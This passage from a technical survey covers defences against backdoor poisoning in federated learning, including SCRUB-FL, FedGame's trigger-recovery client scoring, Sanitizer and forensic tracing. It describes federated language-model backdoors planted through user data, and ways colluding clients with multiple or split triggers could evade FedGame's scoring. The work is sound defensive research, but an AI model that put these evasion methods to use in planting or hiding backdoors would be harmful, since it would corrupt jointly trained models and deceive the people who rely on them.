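### Learning from suspicious training pictures

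Wehbi and colleagues' SCRUB-FL looks for the trigger in the clients' training data. Each client picks out examples that stand out from others with the same label and trains a small image generator on them. The server averages the generators and, after training ends, uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 images that should resemble triggered ones. It then trains the global model to give every class the same probability on these images, and uses 500 clean images to preserve the model's ordinary accuracy.

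In tests with 20% to 40% malicious clients, SCRUB-FL reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 4.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. On traffic signs, it reduced ASR from 99.1% to 3.9%, compared with 37.3% for Neural Cleanse, while accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.2%. Like FLIP and FedBAP, SCRUB-FL does not identify the malicious clients.

SCRUB-FL's main weakness is that only the malicious clients' generators can learn what the trigger looks like, because honest clients have no triggered pictures. Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the instructions, including those for training the generator. An attacker who controls a client's training has no reason to follow them. SCRUB-FL also needs 500 clean pictures, so it reduces the clean-data problem but doesn't remove it.

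### Federated language models

No one seems to have applied trigger inversion to federated training of language models yet. The closest equivalent to FLIP for text is BadLLM-TG, which Zhang and colleagues designed for a single central model whose poisoned training data are available.

One reason may be that many clients in a federated version of FLIP would have to repeat a search as slow as CSO-LLM's each time the model changed. Models that generate free text also have no short list of target labels to search.

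Existing defences for federated language models mostly work on the updates. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main approaches as filtering updates, clipping them and adding noise, or combining several defences. FedGraph is a filter that links clients whose updates point in similar directions, then uses the pattern of links to find groups whose updates are unusually similar. With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, its detection accuracy averaged 95.5% and its false positive rate was 2.3%, but it doesn't reveal the trigger.

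FLIP's assumption that honest clients have clean data also may not hold for federated language models. Companies often train these models on conversations or text from users, and a malicious user can plant poisoned examples there. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten honest clients with poison in 10% of each client's data, and in one test the resulting model had an ASR of 99.8%. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) found that leading defences against malicious clients are ineffective when small amounts of poison are spread across honest clients.

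Under FLIP, such a client would weaken the backdoor through hardening but strengthen it through ordinary training on the poisoned examples.

ProtegoFed removes the poisoned examples before training instead. Each client groups its examples by the changes they would make to the model and sends the server a summary of its main group. The server compares these summaries to help clients recognise their poisoned groups, even when most of a client's data are poisoned. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples without recovering the trigger. Identifying malicious clients would make little sense here, since all the clients followed the rules and the attacker was one of their users.

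## Recovering triggers on the server to score each client

A server that knew the trigger could add it to its own pictures and check which clients' models answered "truck". Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *FedGame* (2023), do this in every training round, using a trigger that the server has recovered itself. (FLForensics has a different lead author, also called Jia.)

### One round of FedGame

The server needs a model that contains the backdoor before it can search for the trigger. If the defence worked in earlier rounds, the current global model contains little or no backdoor. The server therefore builds an unprotected model for the search:

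1. It adds the plain average of all $m$ updates to the global model. This gives an auxiliary model, $a_t = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Delta_i$, which should contain any backdoor that the clients are planting. The clients never receive this model.
2. It searches the auxiliary model for a trigger and a target label $y$, by default with Neural Cleanse.
3. It adds the recovered trigger to its own clean pictures and runs each client's model, $w_t + \Delta_i$, on them.
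4. It calculates a "genuine score" for each client and uses these scores as weights when it updates the real global model.

The score is the share of the server's pictures $D$ that the client's model does not send to the target label:

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\,\big|\{x \in D : f_i(x') = y\}\big|$$

Here $f_i$ is client $i$'s model and $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the recovered trigger. The new global model is

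$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose the server stamps a recovered trigger on 200 pictures, none of them of trucks. An honest client's model labels 10 of the stamped pictures "truck", so the client scores 0.95. A malicious client's model labels 190 of them "truck", so the client scores 0.05. With four honest clients and six malicious ones, weighting the average by these scores reduces the malicious clients' share from 60% to about 7%.

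FedGame is named for the contest between the server and the attackers. A malicious client that poisons more of its data makes its backdoor stronger but lowers its score. In the experiments, each attacker estimates its score with its own trigger, tries poisoning different amounts of data, and picks the best compromise between backdoor strength and score. Ideally, the server would use the trigger that best separates malicious clients from honest ones. Because it doesn't know which clients are malicious, it searches the auxiliary model for a trigger instead.

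### Why an honest majority is unnecessary

FedGame checks each client's predictions on the server's own images against a fixed label, whereas Krum and FLAME compare clients with each other. Other clients affect the score only through the recovered trigger. When there are more attackers, their shared backdoor is stronger in the auxiliary model and probably easier to find.

By the same reasoning, FedGame may have more trouble when there are few attackers. One attacker among ten contributes only a tenth of the average, so the search may miss its trigger and return a natural feature of trucks instead. The haulage firm's model would probably respond strongly to that feature and receive a low score.

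A round without attackers could cause a related problem. Neural Cleanse finds some pattern for every class even in a clean model, and a pattern that works on the auxiliary model may work on every client's model too. All the scores would then be close to zero, but because the server divides them by their sum, a client that scored 0.04 would get twice the weight of one that scored 0.02, even though neither is malicious.

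In the FedGame experiments, 20% to 80% of clients were malicious. Jia and colleagues also sampled only some of the clients in each round and found that the defence still worked. They report no run without attackers, so the experiments don't show how much the weighting harms performance when every client is honest.

### How well FedGame works

The main experiments had ten clients, six of them malicious, and all ten took part in each of 200 rounds. In the non-IID version, about half of each class's pictures went to one client. The table gives the percentages for clean accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR) on the non-IID data. FedGame has two rows because Jia and colleagues tested it both with server pictures like the clients' and with server pictures from a different dataset.

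| Defence | MNIST, scaled updates | CIFAR-10, scaled updates | CIFAR-10, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 / 100.0 | 75.4 / 99.9 | 80.2 / 95.0 |
| Krum | 96.9 / 85.0 | 67.7 / 99.9 | 74.3 / 60.1 |
| Norm clipping | 94.5 / 98.2 | 70.2 / 99.6 | 78.8 / 92.5 |
| FLTrust | 97.7 / 19.6 | 75.1 / 99.8 | 74.6 / 74.4 |
| FedGame, similar pictures | 98.3 / 10.4 | 73.9 / 11.8 | 73.5 / 10.6 |
| FedGame, different pictures | 98.3 / 10.9 | 73.6 / 12.0 | 73.2 / 10.7 |
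| No attack, plain averaging | 99.0 / 9.7 | 80.3 / 9.7 | 80.3 / 9.7 |

Against scaled updates on CIFAR-10, FedGame kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 13%, while the ASR stayed above 95% under every rival defence. An ASR of about 10% means the attack failed, because the test pictures included some from the target class, which even a model without a backdoor would label as the target.

FLTrust is a fairer baseline than Krum because, like FedGame, it doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest. In an experiment on MNIST with 80% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was 99.95% under FLTrust and about 10% under FedGame.

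With FedGame, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was six to seven points lower than in training without an attack. The drop was similar when the clients had IID data, so the skew in their data is probably not the main cause. A more likely cause is that the server learns almost nothing from six of the ten clients, whose data also include ordinary images.

The server's pictures can be very different from the clients'. The server used 5,000 pictures of German traffic signs for CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, and 6,000 pictures of clothing for handwritten digits. This works because the score requires no correct labels and a patch trigger usually works on almost any picture. It might not work for a trigger that affects only cats, or for a backdoor that responds to a natural feature such as a striped wall. When the server had around 500 pictures similar to the clients', equal to only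 1% of the clients' data, the ASR was still 9.7%.

The defense also worked with a rough trigger. When Jia and colleagues cut the search from 100 steps to 20, the recovered trigger was poorer, but the ASR rose only to 13.2%. The recovered trigger has to separate malicious models from benign ones, and it can do this without closely resembling the attacker's. The ASR was 12.4% when the attackers adjusted their trigger during training to make it more effective.

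Computing a score took about 0.15 seconds per client per round. The search is probably slower, but the server runs it only once per round, however many clients take part.

Jia and colleagues measured the average scores of malicious and benign clients, but not the false positive or false negative rates. On MNIST, the malicious clients' average soon fell to zero, while the benign clients' average rose and then levelled off. A server could presumably accuse any client whose score stays near zero, but we can't tell from the averages how often it would wrongly accuse an honest client, such as the haulage firm.

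FedGame needs access to each client's model to score it, so it can't run in this form under secure aggregation. The server could still build the auxiliary model, which needs only the sum of the updates, and recover a trigger from it. It could then use that trigger to test the combined models of small groups of clients, which might give FedGT the backdoor test it lacks.

### What the theorem assumes

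Jia and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can move the global model. Let $\tilde{w}_t$ be the model that FedGame would have produced without the attack. Let $r$ be the sum of the malicious clients' poisoning rates, where a client's rate is the number of poisoned examples it adds divided by the number of its ordinary ones. Six attackers with a rate of 20% each give $r = 1.2$. The theorem assumes that:

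- the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is bowl-shaped and curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction;
- the gradient of the loss never changes faster than a rate $L$ and is never longer than $M$;
- clients train by gradient descent, and the server's learning rate $\eta$ is small enough;
- the attack multiplies each client's share of the average by a factor between $1-r$ and $1+r$.

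After many rounds, the distance between the two models then satisfies

$$\|w_t - \tilde{w}_t\| \le \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\gamma(1+\eta L+2\eta\gamma)} + 2\eta r M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu+2\eta\gamma+\eta^2L^2+2\eta^2L\gamma}}$$

$\gamma$ is $M$ times the sum, over all malicious clients, of each client's poisoning rate multiplied by its share of the average. The theorem also requires $\mu > 2\gamma$.

Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover the models in the experiments. The last assumption in the list also fits poorly when the defence works. Suppose ten clients would normally have equal shares and FedGame excludes six attackers completely. Each honest client's share rises from 10% to 25%, an increase of 150%, so the assumption holds only if $r$ is at least 1.5.

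But the bound is uninformative when $r$ is that large. The first two assumptions already imply that any two models are at most $2M/\mu$ apart, because their gradients would otherwise differ by more than $2M$. The bound is always at least $2rM/\mu$, so it adds nothing once $r$ reaches 1. The evidence for FedGame is therefore essentially experimental.

### Two groups with different triggers

FedGame recovers one trigger and one target label per round, so it could miss a backdoor if colluders planted two. In an invented example with ten clients, four are benign, three train on trigger A (a yellow square with target label "truck") and three train on trigger B (a blue stripe with target label "ship"). The search finds only A. The benign clients score 0.95 and group A scores 0.05, but group B also scores 0.95 because its models don't respond to the yellow square.

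The scores add up to $4 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.05 + 3 \times 0.95 = 6.8$, of which group B contributes 2.85. The table gives each group's share of the average.

| Group | Plain average | Only A recovered | Both recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benign clients | 40% | 56% | 93% |
| Three clients with A | 30% | 2% | 4% |
| Three clients with B | 30% | 42% | 4% |

If the server recovers only trigger A, group B's share rises from 30% to about 42% in that round, because the benign clients and group B divide the weight that group A loses.

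Later rounds might correct this. The global model now contains more of backdoor B, so the next search may find the blue stripe. But group A's models would then score 0.95 and regain their influence. If the search alternated between the two triggers, each group would have an average share of about 22%, about twice what was enough in BackFed's undefended runs, so both backdoors might survive.

The search might also find group A's trigger every time, because A's updates enter the auxiliary model with full weight in every round, even when the server has almost excluded them from the real model. If A's yellow square needs a smaller mask than the blue stripe, a search that returns only the smallest pattern could keep missing the stripe.

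An obvious remedy is to keep every trigger that the outlier test flags and judge each client by the one its model responds to most:

$$p_i = 1 - \max_j q_{ij}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the share of pictures with trigger $j$ that client $i$'s model assigns to that trigger's target label. This would give the last column of the table. It would also raise the risk of false alarms, because one natural feature among the recovered patterns could lower every client's score.

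The FedGame experiments do not cover the two-group case or this remedy, because every attack uses one target label and one trigger, either whole or split. Lian and colleagues note that none of the defences they compare is designed for several coordinated targets.

### When the recovered trigger covers only part of the backdoor

A trigger split into pieces could cause a similar problem even if all the attackers want the same label. Suppose four clients each train on a piece in a different corner of the image, and the search returns only the top-left piece. The client that trained on that piece gets a low score, but the other three clients' models may not respond to it, so those clients could keep nearly full weight.

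FedGame stopped the split trigger in the table above, but that test used the original DBA layout, with the pieces close together. A repair experiment by Lian and colleagues suggests that the corner layout may be harder to stop. They trained CIFAR-10 models with four attackers, who used either the full trigger or one piece each, and tried to repair the finished models with 100 clean pictures. For all 30 models, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern that produced the target label 99% of the time. They then added that pattern to the 100 pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on them for five passes.

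Each cell gives the ASR of the attackers' full trigger before and after the repair, in per cent.

| Network and layout | Trained on the full trigger | Trained on separate pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pieces close together | 87.0 / 20.9 | 86.4 / 11.7 |
| VGG-11, pieces close together | 81.1 / 27.7 | 75.4 / 19.0 |
| ResNet-18, pieces in the corners | 85.7 / 35.4 | 92.7 / 58.4 |

The split backdoor was easier to remove than the full one when its pieces were close together, but harder when they were in the corners, where it kept an ASR of 58.4%, compared with 35.4% for the full trigger. In the corner layout, its ASR was higher in all five seeds, by 13.0 to 47.7 points, although it had started only about seven points ahead.

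The recovered patterns worked almost perfectly on every model, so the server would have had no warning that this repair would be less successful. The search may have found a pattern related to only some of the pieces, so that much of the model's response to the others survived the repair. However, the best single piece had an ASR of only 11.2% after the repair, so the surviving backdoor needed several pieces together. Lian and colleagues leave the cause open.

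The repair reduced clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Two methods that don't recover a trigger, fine-tuning on clean pictures and pruning neurons before fine-tuning, reduced it by about as much and left the backdoors in place. Each method ran in only one configuration, with 100 pictures, so a better-tuned search or more data might narrow the gap between the layouts. The experiment measured repair, not client scores, so it can't show how many of the four attackers FedGame would have caught.

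### A separate trigger for each client

The server could avoid both problems by searching each client's model for triggers before averaging. It would then find the blue stripe in the model of a client in group B, whatever the other clients were doing. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024) describes a system called Sanitizer that does this for a different purpose.

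Sanitizer is designed for a setting where clients own the model jointly and may plant backdoors as watermarks. A client can later prove that it took part in training by showing that its secret trigger works. A malicious client could use the same permission to plant a harmful backdoor, so Sanitizer aims to make every trigger fail on natural pictures and work only on an artificial background, such as a solid colour, assigned to the client that planted it.

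Searching 20 full models in every round would be slow, so Sanitizer reduces the work in two ways. The first is to search a small part of each network. The server trains a copy of the client's model to perform worse on clean pictures, and measures how far the weights of each unit (a neuron or a channel) move:

$$U = \sum_j \big|\theta_j^{\text{after}} - \theta_j^{\text{before}}\big|$$

Luo and Chow found that units involved in a backdoor tend to move the most. The server copies the top 20% in each layer into a smaller network. On CIFAR-10, these networks classified only 14.6% of ordinary pictures correctly but still responded to the trigger 99.98% of the time. Removing most of the ordinary features should also make the trigger easier to distinguish from those that remain.

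The second is to spread the search over all training rounds. In each round, the server makes only two passes over its clean data for each client, starting from the mask and pattern from the previous round. It also sets the suspected units to zero in the client's model before averaging. After training, it teaches the global model to ignore the recovered triggers on natural pictures and respond to them on the assigned backgrounds.

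Together, the two steps reduced the memory needed per client model from 1,322 to 194 MB and the server's time per round from 142.5 to 28.1 seconds.

The main test had 20 clients, each with its own trigger. Ten triggers were harmful and ten were watermarks. On CIFAR-10, Sanitizer reduced the average attack success rate of the harmful triggers from 97.0% to 12.2%. Clean accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 88.1% without Sanitizer and 92.1% in a model without backdoors. Sanitizer also worked when two clients used the same white square as a trigger with different target labels.

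Luo and Chow also tried cleaning the model only after training, which left the ASR at 98.1%. They report that recovering the triggers from the finished model did not appear feasible without Sanitizer. One reason may be that 20 triggers shared ten labels, and a search for one label returns one pattern at a time. FedGame's auxiliary model is also an average of all the clients' models, so recovering this many triggers from it might be difficult too.

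The per-client search should also work on hostile clients. Besides scoring each client, the server could compare the recovered triggers and labels and treat clients with similar ones as a possible group of colluders. This would link a trigger to the clients who planted it. Luo and Chow don't test this use.

Sanitizer doesn't identify malicious clients, because it treats watermarks and harmful backdoors alike. Its search could also find a convincing trigger in an honest client's model, and in the haulage firm's model it might well return a wheel. The results can't show how often this would happen, because every client in the main test had either a watermark or a harmful backdoor.

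The assumed attackers are also fairly predictable, poisoning 10% of their data in every round and otherwise following the training procedure. A client that changed its trigger between rounds would disrupt the search, which continues from the previous round's result. Sampling clients would also slow the search. If the server drew ten of 100 clients per round, each client's search would get about a tenth of the usual steps.

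Sanitizer was less effective on skewed data. The ASR rose from 12.5% at $\alpha = 0.9$ to 17.9% at $\alpha = 0.7$, and clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 77.2%. Many of the detection experiments described earlier used much more skewed data, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

### Using the trigger to tune other defences

A server can also use a recovered trigger without scoring clients. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that adjusts a combination of existing defences each round, for example by changing how tightly updates are clipped. It first trains the policy against simulated attacks. During real training, the server gives the policy an estimate of how well the backdoor currently works by reconstructing approximate client data from the updates and searching for the trigger.

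In one CIFAR-10 test, the server knew the target label but not the trigger. Without the reconstructed data and recovered trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Li and colleagues report "nearly a 70% mitigation" from adding both at once, so the separate contribution of the trigger search is unknown.

Reconstructing the clients' data also conflicts with the main reason for using federated learning. Li and colleagues distort the reconstructed pictures to protect privacy, but a server that can reconstruct them could presumably keep the undistorted versions. FedGame uses pictures from an unrelated dataset instead, which seems preferable where it works.

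### Replacing the caught input in forensic tracing

FLForensics needs a caught input that activates the backdoor. A server that had recovered the trigger from the finished model could use its own clean pictures instead, with the trigger added. If $D$ is a set of pictures from classes other than the target label $y$, client $i$'s first score would become

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{t \in \Omega_i} \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(x', y; w_t)^\top \Delta_{i,t}$$

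where $x'$ is again a picture with the recovered trigger and $\Omega_i$ contains the stored rounds in which the client took part. The second score, on random noise, would stay the same.

This combination is an inference from the two methods. The FedGame experiments don't include it, and the FLForensics experiments started from actual attack inputs rather than recovered triggers. With it, the server could investigate before the attacker used the backdoor, average over many pictures instead of relying on one, and avoid depending on a report from someone who might be dishonest. If the server recovered several triggers, it could trace each one separately.

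FedGame's success with a rough trigger is mildly encouraging, but tracing probably needs a more accurate one. FedGame searches for a new trigger in every round and applies it to models from that round, whereas tracing would apply a trigger recovered from the final model to models from every round of training. Grey speckles that happen to activate the final model's backdoor may have had little effect on earlier models, so the malicious clients' updates might not stand out when the server scores them on the speckles.

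The greater danger is that the search returns a false trigger, such as a natural feature of trucks. The clients who taught the model that feature would be honest ones with many truck images. The noise score offers some protection, but FLForensics can accuse innocent clients even when no backdoor works, as it did in the test with the 2×2-pixel trigger. A server would need good evidence that the pattern is a planted trigger before using it to accuse anyone.

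A simulation could test the idea with fairly little compute by running FLForensics twice on the same stored updates, once with the attacker's trigger and once with the recovered one. The test should include clean models for which the search still returned a pattern, to measure how often the method would flag clients when no backdoor exists.
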